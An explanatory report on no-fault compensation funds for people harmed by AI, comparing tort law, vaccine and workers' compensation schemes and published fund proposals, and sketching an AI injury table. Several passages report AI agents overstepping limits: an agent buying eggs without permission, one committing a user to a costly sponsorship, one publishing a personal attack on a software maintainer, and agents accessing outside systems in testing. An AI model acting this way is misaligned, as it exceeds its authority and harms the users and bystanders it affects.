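# No-fault compensation funds for harms caused by AI, and what their claims can teach

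## What a no-fault compensation fund is and why people propose one for AI

A no-fault compensation fund pays people who suffer a particular kind of injury, whether or not anyone was careless. The injured person must show that the fund covers the injury and that a covered product or activity caused it. The money usually comes from a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry or its customers. Workers' compensation, which pays employees who get hurt at work, is the oldest large example, and the United States has run a similar programme for vaccine injuries since the late 1980s. Several authors now propose such funds for people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

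Without a fund, an injured person has to rely on tort law, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. Much of the case for a fund consists of criticisms of tort law, so it helps to start with what a lawsuit would require of the injured person.

### One injury, three routes

Suppose a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chat assistant in his pharmacy's app whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant says yes. Doctors have long known that the combination can cause bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Several firms contributed to that answer. A developer built the underlying AI model, a software company adapted it for pharmacies, and the pharmacy chain was the deployer, the firm that used it in a service.

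He could sue for negligence, but he would have to prove that one of these firms failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the bleed. He would need to show what a careful firm would have done (perhaps tested the model on common drug interactions, or passed such questions to a human pharmacist) and that this one didn't do it. The firms hold the test records. If he wins, the careless firm or its insurer pays for his medical bills, lost earnings and pain, and in the United States possibly punitive damages. If the firms tested thoroughly and the model failed anyway, he gets nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) describes the same all-or-nothing pattern in ordinary US vaccine suits, where a claimant who cannot prove one element receives no compensation and each side generally pays its own legal costs whatever the result.

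Under strict liability, a defendant answers for the harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. Tran (2025) reports in *Who Foots the Bill?* that legal scholars in the United States particularly support fault-based liability, while strict liability is gaining ground in Europe. For products, though, the manufacturer pays only if the claimant proves a defect. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A flat error about warfarin would probably meet that test. It is much less clear whether an assistant would be defective if it gave good advice a hundred thousand times and then bad advice once, on a question where doctors themselves might hesitate. In many US states, the patient would also have to show that a safer design was available,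 which is quite close to proving carelessness.

With a no-fault fund, he would submit his hospital records and the chat transcript. He wouldn't need to show a defect or negligence. He would still need to show that the assistant's answer led to the bleed, which isn't easy because people on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking ibuprofen. The fund would pay him out of the levy, so every contributing firm would share the cost, including firms with no connection to the pharmacy. He would probably get less than he would from a successful lawsuit, and under many designs he would give up some or all of his right to sue.

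### The two founding bargains

Injured workers in the nineteenth century had roughly the same problem as the pharmacy customer has now. An employee who lost a hand in a machine had to prove the employer's negligence, and the employer could often defeat the claim by arguing that the worker had been careless too, had accepted the danger by taking the job, or had a fellow worker to blame. Most injured workers got little, but a few won large verdicts that employers could not predict. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and US states followed, mostly from 1911 on, with workers' compensation laws. Under these laws, the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of blame. In exchange, the employee gives up most suits against the employer and accepts a certain but limited payment, commonly medical costs and about two thirds of lost wages, with nothing for pain.

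The US vaccine programme grew out of a different worry, that lawsuits would threaten the supply of vaccines. In the early 1980s many parents sued, alleging that the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus, had caused brain damage. Later research mostly failed to support the allegation, but manufacturers still had to defend the suits, and by 1984 only one US manufacturer remained. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 amid concern, according to the Congressional Research Service, that lawsuits could deter innovation, lead to shortages and lower immunisation rates. Compensation comes from a trust fund financed by excise taxes on the manufacturers. Claimants need not prove negligence or a defect, and for conditions on a published injury table the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause if symptoms appear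 within a set time. Manufacturers gained protection from most lawsuits, though claimants who are dissatisfied with the result can still sue, within limits.

Some of these bargains fit AI better than others. In 1986 Congress badly wanted to keep vaccines on the market. AI developers show little sign of withdrawing their products for fear of lawsuits, so a legislature has less reason to offer them the same protection. Workers' compensation is a closer match, but an injured employee knows who the employer is, while the patient with the ulcer may not even know that the software company exists. The case for an AI fund therefore depends heavily on the benefit to victims and on the claim that AI injuries are unusually hard to sue over.

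### Why AI injuries fit lawsuits badly

Part of the difficulty is that AI systems are opaque. Someone claiming negligence has to show what went wrong and why someone should have foreseen it. Tran points out that even designers of large neural networks often struggle to explain how a given input produced a given output, which hides both the breach of duty and its link to the harm. The warfarin patient can show that the answer was bad, but not whether it came from a gap in the training data, a careless adaptation by the software company, or an instruction the pharmacy added to make the assistant sound more reassuring.

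Each of those explanations points to a different defendant, so every firm in the chain has a reason to blame another. The patient has to understand the firms' contracts and engineering before knowing whom to sue. Some legislators have started to stop businesses from blaming the AI itself. A Utah law that Tran cites prevents a business from escaping liability for breaking consumer protection rules by arguing that an AI made the offending statement.

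Tran writes specifically about regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a firm tests a product while regulators relax some of the usual rules. Relaxed rules make negligence harder to prove, because claimants often establish carelessness by pointing to a rule the firm broke. That argument for a fund is weak outside a sandbox. The points about opacity and divided responsibility apply much more widely, but they support a fund less directly than they seem to. Opacity makes it hard to prove causation as well as fault, and a fund removes only the need to prove fault. If nobody can tell whether an AI system contributed to an injury, the fund's staff will have as much trouble deciding the claim as a judge would, unless the fund adopts presumptions like those in the vaccine table.

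A defendant may also be unable to pay. Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it had faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

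The terms of the sale matter more to an injured person than the price. In Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms gets the business without its old debts. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim can then collect only from the sale proceeds, usually after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid, or from any insurance the company carried.

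Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It would be wrong to conclude from this that injury claims caused the failure, but the cause makes little difference to claimants, because the company has no money to pay them either way.

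Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. This leaves injured people without full compensation and also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose a start-up with $30 million in assets sells a product that could do $300 million of harm. Its owners can lose only the first $30 million, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them no financial reason to guard against the rest. A fund that collects its levy in advance can still pay after a contributor collapses, which is probably its clearest advantage over a lawsuit. The advantage is largest when the defendant is a small company, since the biggest AI developers could pay a great many injury claims themselves.

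### The law in December 2026

European lawmakers spent several years on two responses to these problems and kept one. The other was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by giving claimants better access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but the dispute has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the argument had intensified after AI agents accessed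 outside organisations' systems during testing. Kokalari's reply seems to answer only half the complaint, because the AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them but doesn't compensate the people harmed.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text had 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day), and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its provisions meet each of the difficulties above at least part of the way:

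- **Opacity.** Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant may rebut the presumption.
- **Many firms.** Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU is liable too.
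- **Insolvency.** Where the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may use or create compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

So EU law already leaves room for a levy-funded scheme as a backstop, though it doesn't oblige any country to build one.

The European Union's directive still leaves large gaps. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, and it excludes property and data in professional use. Someone whose only harm is that an AI agent lost their money has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions this alongside a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with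 the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for systems that behave in ways their makers did not expect. Member states have some freedom to remove it. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive also depends on national parliaments, which have moved at very different speeds. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of 27 countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five, including Spain, with no known public progress. Germany has since finished. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted on 8 October and the law was published on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. An EU directive does not by itself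 give one private party rights against another, so until the Austrian parliament acts, an injured Austrian will have to rely mainly on the old law. Even in Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes, courts have yet to work out when a software error justifies damages.

American courts, meanwhile, are applying existing product liability and negligence law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character Technologies over her son's suicide go forward on both grounds, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The judge did not decide whether the design was defective.

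### Paying victims and learning from failures

Many people who favour a fund also hope it would make AI systems safer, because each claim records a failure whose cause someone could fix. In machine learning, a training signal is the feedback that adjusts a model. This report uses the term more broadly to mean any information from a failure that a developer uses to change a model, its safeguards or its tests.

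One scheme could plausibly both compensate people harmed by AI and help show what went wrong. When someone sues a developer, its lawyers advise silence, and many suits end in a confidential settlement. People can claim on a no-fault fund without accusing the developer, which gives it less reason to stay silent. The fund also receives claims from across the industry. One bleeding ulcer at one pharmacy looks like bad luck, but forty at five chains that use the same model look like a fault in the model.

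A fund could just as easily have the opposite result. Insurance economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of harm. A flat levy encourages this because a careless developer pays no more than a careful one. A fund also gives up evidence that lawsuits can uncover. Claimants who must prove fault have every reason to search a company's test results and internal messages, which courts can force it to hand over, but claimants have no reason to look if they need to prove only injury and cause. The scheme could then weaken the pressure to be careful, reveal nothing about why systems fail, and still pay badly if its payout limits are low or its staff reject most claims.

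The pharmacy customer's file would contain a hospital record and a transcript, which are enough to pay him but don't explain why the model got warfarin wrong. The developer is the firm best placed to find out, but under the simplest kind of fund it would pay its levy and never hear about him.

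## The proposals made so far and what each side gives up

*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) proposed a US federal fund for people hurt in crashes of fully automated vehicles. The fund would protect a manufacturer from lawsuits only if the manufacturer shared its data and fixed the faults that a regulator identified. This is the clearest attempt so far to make firms do more than pay a levy. Most of the other proposals concentrate on payment and are vague about how to learn from the claims.

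### Pearl's fund for driverless cars

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Pearl's fund would cover only Level 5 and Level 4, which also needs no human help but works only in certain conditions. At Levels 2 and 3 a person still has to watch the road or take over on request, and Pearl expects inattentive drivers to cause many of the crashes. A fund that covered those crashes would pay for drivers' mistakes and might soon run out of money. Pearl also excludes property damage, because ordinary car insurance already pays for it.

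A sales tax on each vehicle, split equally between buyer and seller, would finance the fund. Pearl roughly estimates the tax at less than $1,000 a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, would run the fund. Pearl rejected letting the industry run its own fund, partly because of the claims facility set up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP financed that facility and hired its administrator, which critics saw as a conflict of interest.

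Suppose a driverless car breaks a pedestrian's leg. Under Pearl's proposal, she would send NHTSA a short petition with her medical records, and wouldn't need a lawyer. She would have to do this even if she meant to sue, because nobody could go to court before the fund had made a decision. She could then refuse the award and go to court, or accept it and lose the right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer. If she accepted, she could still sue anyone else who helped cause the crash, such as another driver or a construction company. The award would cover her financial losses in full. Pearl leaves the fund's administrators to decide what to pay for pain and suffering, and notes that the vaccine programme caps it at $250,000.

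If she accepted, she would also lose the chance to make the manufacturer explain itself. Pearl takes this loss seriously. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some victims' relatives turned down a federal compensation fund because they wanted the airlines to answer in court for letting armed hijackers board. Nearly all of them later settled, so the airlines never had to answer for it at a public trial.

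Manufacturers could choose whether to join. Those that stayed out would face ordinary lawsuits, while those that joined would enter a data-sharing and design improvement programme run by NHTSA. Pearl suggests that the regulator might, for example, require a firm to disclose every cyber vulnerability it has identified, install a particular security patch in all its vehicles, or deal with a design problem by a deadline. A firm that refused would lose the fund's protection.

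Pearl has two reasons for this condition. One is that NHTSA was struggling to keep up with the technology. In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, NHTSA asked manufacturers for safety reports, but the policy was only guidance, and a firm that ignored it seemed to face no consequences. Formal rules take a long time to write, and the firms knew far more about the technology than NHTSA did. The membership condition would let NHTSA obtain information and insist on repairs without writing a new rule each time.

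The other reason is moral hazard, since the tax on each car is the same whatever the manufacturer's crash record. Pearl answers that the regulator would find safety problems, work out solutions and make the manufacturer adopt them. Pearl thinks this would "significantly reduce, if not entirely eliminate" the moral hazard.

That seems too confident. Liability gives a firm a reason to take precautions that nobody outside the firm has thought of, while NHTSA can demand only the repairs it knows to ask for. The threat of expulsion from the programme is also awkward to carry out, because the manufacturer's future victims would lose access to the fund although they had done nothing wrong. A regulator would probably hesitate to expel a manufacturer for anything less than a serious refusal to comply.

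The condition also depends on tort law, because a manufacturer will open its records only if it fears lawsuits more than it dislikes disclosure. American manufacturers have not always had much reason to fear them. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that Uber and Tesla escaped liability in most cases over crashes involving automated driving. In August 2025, a US jury for the first time found Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. But the outcome in many of those cases depended on a human driver who should have been watching. A Level 4 car has no such driver to blame, so its manufacturer would have more reason to join.

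It is less clear how the claims themselves would lead to safer cars. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving Lexus cars pulled out around some sandbags in Mountain View, California, and sideswiped a city bus. The software had misjudged the traffic, as had the Google employee on board, who expected the bus to slow down. Nobody was hurt, so nobody could have claimed on a fund like Pearl's, and NHTSA would have learned of the misjudgement only through the data programme. Even where someone is hurt, Pearl describes no way for a paid claim to trigger an investigation. The same agency would at least receive both the claims and the data, but its staff would have to connect the two themselves.

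Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, revived the idea in what they call a sketch. Congress would set up the fund, and it would replace only tort claims, so criminal and civil investigations of a manufacturer could continue. They suggest charging manufacturers by the mile driven, which would suit a company that runs driverless taxis and may never sell a car. They would exclude manufacturers that deliberately break safety standards or commit fraud, and they leave open whether to exclude negligent ones. Excluding negligent manufacturers would bring back the argument about fault that a fund is supposed to avoid.

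Totaro and Raso assume that manufacturers would have to provide accident and safety data, but they don't settle which data or how much of it the public would see. Pearl wants a fund to give courts "breathing room" to work out the law on automated vehicles, but Totaro and Raso concede that if most claims go to a fund, courts will have fewer cases in which to do it.

### Funds for other kinds of AI

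Courts generally hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways that nobody expected. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, build their proposal around this gap. In one of their examples, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf photograph had snow in it and no husky photograph did, so the system learned to look for snow and labelled huskies in the snow as wolves. The researchers had chosen the photographs this way on purpose, but a developer with millions of pictures could introduce the same flaw without noticing.

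Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the deposit insurance that repays savers when a bank fails. A scheme would pay when a victim cannot win in court because the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too complicated or expensive. Existing regulators would each run a scheme for their own sector, such as health care or finance. AI firms would pay in advance, at rates that reflect the risk they pose. Erdélyi and Erdélyi lean towards compulsory membership, because the least reliable firms would be the most eager to join a voluntary scheme.

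Erdélyi and Erdélyi adopt Pearl's simple claims procedure, including the rule that accepting an award ends the right to sue. They describe Pearl's data-sharing condition but don't adopt it. Setting rates that reflect risk would require information about failures, and they don't explain who would have to supply it. In the journal version, they say the funding arrangements should depend on whether the schemes are also meant to steer AI innovation.

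Unforeseeability is an awkward criterion for such a scheme. Any pharmacist could have foreseen the warfarin patient's bleeding ulcer, so the patient could qualify only by showing that a lawsuit was impractical. Once a scheme has paid for a new kind of failure and published the case, that kind of failure is foreseeable, and the next victim might be able to sue. That would be good for deterrence but would also give developers a reason to oppose publication.

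In the same paper, Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose making negligence harder to prove where harm is foreseeable. Under a well-known American test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This is written as P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of the precaution. They would add U, the economic and social benefit of AI innovation, so that the firm is negligent only if P × L > B + U.

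A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss is an expected loss of $1,000. Under Hand's version, a firm that skips a $600 safety test is negligent. But if the court sets U, the product's benefit, at $500, the firm is not negligent, because the expected loss is less than $1,100, the sum of the test's cost and U. This is a large concession to ask of victims, and it is hard to justify when the precaution, like this test, would leave the product just as useful.

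Another way to limit what a fund covers is to use the EU's AI Act, which already defines which systems count as high-risk. A European fund could pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by these systems, whether or not they were defective. The provider, which is the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, would contribute to the fund, or the distributor would if the provider were outside the EU. One assessor could decide simple claims, and a panel of three could decide harder ones. People could still sue over property damage and purely financial losses, and the fund might sue a firm to recover what it had paid. The fund could rely on the AI Act's existing duty to report serious incidents, though somebody would still have to match the reports to the claims.

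Tran wants the state to pay for harm done by AI products on trial in regulatory sandboxes. At present that bill mostly falls on the firms. Providers in the EU's sandboxes stay fully liable for damage to third parties, and Utah's rules expressly protect the state from claims. Tran's scheme would run alongside strict liability, so victims might not have to give up anything. Tran leaves the detailed design to each country. (Tran also draws on Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, who argued in 2021 that the arrival of AI gives a new reason for no-fault compensation in health care.)

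Tran shares the hope that a fund will make firms more candid and that regulators and developers will learn from the claims, but the proposal does not require firms to take part in this. Keeping strict liability also makes that hope less realistic, because firms that still face lawsuits have a reason to keep quiet.

Haykel writes about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against this. Haykel compares lawsuits, immunity from lawsuits and no-fault payment, and suggests that lawmakers could combine the last two. A developer would get immunity only if it submitted to outside audits and joined a no-fault scheme. The immunity could be partial. For example, it might cap damages or cover only claims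 by customers who chose to use the agent, so that bystanders could still sue.

Granting immunity in exchange for audits is risky while nobody knows how to audit these systems well. Haykel points out that OpenAI had cleared Operator for limited release before it bought the eggs, and that private auditors who need developers as clients may compete by being lenient. The proposal starts more modestly, with a pilot fund for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. The minimum would keep the number of claims manageable, but it would probably exclude the egg purchase, even though a case like that exposes a failed safeguard while doing little harm. Haykel would also have the federal government collect reports of AI failures, mainly so that a fund's administrators could work out what to charge. Those reports could include the egg purchase even if the fund never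 paid for it.

Only Pearl makes sharing data a firm condition of protection. Totaro and Raso intend something similar, Haykel would collect reports outside the fund, and Tran relies on firms becoming more candid.

| Proposal | Harms covered | Who pays | Who runs it | What victims give up | What firms give up | Must firms share data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Injury and death in crashes of Level 4 and 5 vehicles | Buyers and sellers, through a sales tax | NHTSA | Suits against the manufacturer, if they accept an award | Half the tax, data, some control over design | Yes, though NHTSA decides what |
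| Totaro and Raso | Injury and death caused by automated vehicles | Manufacturers, perhaps with federal money | NHTSA or the courts | Tort claims, if they take part | Contributions and some data | Yes, contents undecided |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Harm that is unforeseeable or impractical to sue over | AI firms, according to risk | Regulators in each sector | The right to sue, if they accept an award | Contributions, preferably compulsory | No stated duty |
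| Fund tied to the EU's AI Act | Death and personal injury from high-risk systems | Providers or distributors | Assessors and panels | Undecided | Contributions, and perhaps repayment | Only under the AI Act's own duty |
| Tran | Harm from products in sandboxes | The state | Undecided | Undecided | Very little | No, only hoped for |
| Haykel | Harm from AI agents | Developers | Undecided | Possibly some rights to sue | Contributions and outside audits | Through a separate federal programme |

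### The objection to displacing lawsuits

Supporters of a fund for driverless cars often argue that lawsuits could delay or even destroy a technology that would save many lives. *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* (Johnson, 2021) argues that they exaggerate the danger, because the evidence from road tests and the legal limits on combining many people's claims make it unlikely that liability will overwhelm the industry.

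Johnson weighs that small risk against the drawbacks of closing off the courts. Manufacturers might do less about safety. An administrative fund could not easily reproduce the individual rights and democratic values that the civil courts protect. Established carmakers and large technology firms would gain much more than anyone else. Congress has also been reluctant to close off the courts. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bipartisan bill that died in the Senate in 2018, would have overridden several kinds of state law on automated vehicles but left injury claims alone.

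Johnson lists Pearl among the advocates of a "virtually exclusive" fund, which is a little unfair, because Pearl would let victims reject the award and sue. But research that Pearl cites suggests that more people choose a fund when its payments come close to what they could win in court, so a generous fund might become almost exclusive in practice, even if victims could still sue. Pearl's data condition better addresses the worry about safety, but its effect depends on how well NHTSA uses the data.

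Johnson seems to have the stronger argument about the threat to the industry. Pearl rejects taxpayer funding partly because American carmaking is a $1.84 trillion market and faces nothing like the crisis that airlines faced after September 11. An industry in that position can probably survive some lawsuits. Tran also accepts that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI, but argues for acting before they do.

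But this objection applies mainly to funds that protect an industry by keeping people out of court. It is much weaker against a fund meant to pay people who would otherwise get nothing, such as the customers of a bankrupt start-up. Such a fund doesn't have to bar lawsuits, and Haykel describes two American arrangements that allow at least some. No-fault car insurance pays for ordinary injuries but lets people sue over severe ones. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then pursues the polluter for the money.

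Both arrangements make Pearl's bargain harder to strike. A firm that still expects lawsuits gains less from joining a fund, so it will hand over less data in return. A legislature that wanted to allow lawsuits and still learn from failures would probably have to require disclosure instead of offering immunity in exchange for it.

### Public money for private risk

Tran's 2025 proposal is open to a different complaint, that taxpayers would compensate people injured by AI while firms keep the revenue from it. Tran acknowledges this, describing the scheme as a form of innovation subsidy that socialises the cost of unforeseen harm.

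The argument for this is that the state helps create the risk by designing and supervising the trial. Tran adds that small firms, especially in poorer countries, cannot afford large claims, so making them pay in full would favour big companies. Governments have also accepted a similar bargain for vaccines. According to Tran, the number of countries with no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries rose from 28 in December 2019 to more than 130 within two years, as countries prepared for COVID-19 vaccination.

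The comparison with vaccines is the weakest part of this. People who get vaccinated often protect others too, so the public has a good reason to share the cost of the rare injuries. An AI product being tested may benefit few people besides its maker and customers. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks what could justify public backing for private technological risk when the technology doesn't clearly produce a public good, as vaccination and renewable energy do. Tran leaves the question unresolved, but also notes that large insurers have begun to pilot cover for losses from chatbots' false statements. Where private insurers will cover a risk, the state has less reason to, although Tran thinks governments may still have to step in where insurance markets are weak.

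The argument from supervision is stronger, and it supports some public responsibility for a trial that a regulator designed and approved. Tran would extend that responsibility to products that have passed through a sandbox and gone on general sale, but the argument is weaker there because the firm is earning ordinary profits from them. Even during a trial, the state could pay the victim first and then recover the money from the firm, as the oil spill fund does.

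A levy on the industry avoids most of the complaint, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi would normally keep both public money and users' contributions out of their schemes. In practice, users may still pay indirectly. Pearl expects manufacturers to pass on their half of the sales tax through higher prices. If they do, buyers of driverless cars would pay for nearly all of the injuries.

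## Deciding which harms are covered and how a claimant proves AI caused them

Staff at a no-fault fund still have to separate the injuries a product caused from those that would have happened anyway. Some people who fall ill the week after a vaccine would have fallen ill without it. Similarly, many people who lose money, take the wrong medicine or harm themselves will have used a chatbot recently, whether or not it contributed.

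### How a vaccine claim works

In the main US vaccine programme, an injured person starts a claim by filing a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). According to an earlier guide by the Service, the claimant sends medical records showing that they received a covered vaccine and that the injury lasted more than six months, required surgery in hospital or ended in death. Injury claims are generally due within three years of the first symptom, according to the same guide.

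The court assigns the case to one of eight special masters, who act much like judges. HHS staff review the medical records, and the department has 90 days to set out its objections, though it often gets more time. About 60% of successful claims end in a settlement. In the others, the special master decides from the documents or holds a hearing with expert witnesses.

A successful claimant receives lost earnings, medical costs that nobody else has paid, and a capped sum for pain and suffering. If the special master dismisses the claim, the claimant can appeal to a judge of the same court and then to a federal appeals court. A claimant who does not reject the final judgment within 90 days loses the right to sue the manufacturer. Few people would want to sue anyway, because the manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

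The injury table mostly determines how hard a claim is to prove. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research group, counts 14 injuries on the table across 16 types of vaccine. The table lists chronic arthritis, for example, only for vaccines that contain rubella, and the symptoms must begin between 7 and 42 days after the injection. A woman whose joints swell on day 20 has to prove the vaccination, the diagnosis and the date her symptoms began, but she doesn't have to explain how a vaccine could inflame her joints. The special master presumes that it did. The American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that this presumption fails if the evidence points to another cause.

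If her joints swell on day 60, she can still claim, but without the presumption, even though her illness might be exactly the same. She must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused the arthritis, which will probably take an expert report and published research.

### Two American programmes with very different results

COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for products used in public health emergencies. KFF found that the main programme had decided 25,026 petitions by September 2025 and judged 12,019 of them (48%) compensable. By March 2026, the emergency programme had received 10,981 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and decided 6,827. It found 95 eligible, or 1.4% of those decided.

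Weak claims may explain part of the gap. People filed about 16 claims per million doses of COVID-19 vaccine with the emergency programme, compared with 2.6 per million doses with the main programme. But the main programme found 1.89 compensable claims per million doses, while the emergency programme found 0.14. Some of that difference may come from the vaccines, and some from the main programme's coverage of shoulder injuries caused by the injection. Differences between the programmes' rules probably account for much of the rest.

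The emergency programme had no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, so every claimant had to prove that the vaccine caused their injury. The standard of proof is also higher than in the main programme. The University of Oxford's *United States of America Covid Vaccine NFCS* quotes it as "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". Claimants have only one year from vaccination to file, and with a new vaccine, that year may well end before anyone has done the research needed.

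HHS staff decide emergency claims without a hearing. A claimant can ask the department to reconsider, but no court can review the result, and the claimant can sue only over wilful misconduct. The main programme typically pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails. The emergency programme never does, even though its claimants face a heavier burden of proof. A dedicated tax funds the main programme, while the emergency programme depends on what Congress appropriates.

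In July 2026 HHS proposed a first injury table for COVID-19 products, according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The proposal came more than five years after the first vaccinations. A new AI fund would start in much the same position as the emergency programme, with unfamiliar products and little research on their effects on people. If it also required compelling scientific evidence, it would probably reject nearly all claimants.

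### How other countries deal with uncertain causes

Other countries have faced the same uncertainty about COVID-19 vaccines and reached very different results. Chu, Chang and Ho's *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems* found that Japan had approved 74% of the claims it reviewed and the United Kingdom 2.6%, with a median of about 27% across the 14 schemes. Whether a scheme was funded by taxes or a levy had no apparent effect on its approval rate. The schemes also cover different injuries, so the rates don't depend only on how each scheme decides causation. The British scheme, for instance, pays only people with at least 60% disablement.

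Even so, proving cause was the main obstacle in Britain. Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod's *Policy Briefing*, part of an Oxford study of these schemes, reports on 7,936 British claims up to September 2024. Medical assessors rejected 93% because they did not accept that the vaccine had caused the disability. Of the 579 claimants who passed that test, 391 failed because their disability was not severe enough.

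Taiwan's assessors can classify an injury as "associated" with the vaccine, "unassociated" or "indeterminate". Claimants with indeterminate injuries are still paid, but less than those with associated injuries. According to Chu and colleagues, Taiwan had paid 820 claimants by April 2024, and 622 of them were in the indeterminate group. Those 622, about three quarters of the people paid, might have received nothing if Taiwan had required proof that the vaccine probably caused the injury.

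Poland and Latvia simplify this further by treating the list of side effects in a vaccine's official product information as an injury table, although a side effect can be listed because of correlation alone. Gyurko and colleagues favor this approach in a pandemic because trained caseworkers can check a list without consulting a medical expert for each claim. Australia uses such a list but also requires that the vaccine was the most likely cause, and it has approved only about 13% of claims.

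An AI fund could copy Taiwan's smaller payments fairly easily, but the Polish method would be harder. Many AI developers publish lists of their models' known weaknesses, but if each listed weakness made it easier to claim, developers would have a reason to list fewer. A regulator would have to control what was listed, as medicines regulators do.

### A draft injury table for AI

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) collects several cases of the kind an AI injury table would have to deal with. In one, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another, an agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. Yao also discusses the Character Technologies lawsuits and a court filing in which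 lawyers cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented.

The draft below covers four harms of this kind. Its time limits are illustrative, and a real fund would need data to set them.

| Harm | Evidence the claimant needs | Time window | Other causes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a payment, or commits the user to one, without permission | Bank record or contract, plus a log showing the instruction and no approval | The agent acts while it has access; the user reports it within 60 days of the charge appearing | The user approved it; a relative or thief used the account; the seller made a mistake |
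| An assistant gives a wrong medical recommendation | The answer, a standard reference that contradicts it, medical records, and some sign that the patient followed the advice | Set for each danger, such as bleeding within 14 days of taking ibuprofen with warfarin | Existing illness; other medicines; the same advice from a doctor |
| A person harms themselves after using a chatbot | Medical or coroner's record, plus a log in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or explained a method | Within 30 days of that exchange | An earlier plan or attempt; a recent crisis; encouragement from other people or websites |
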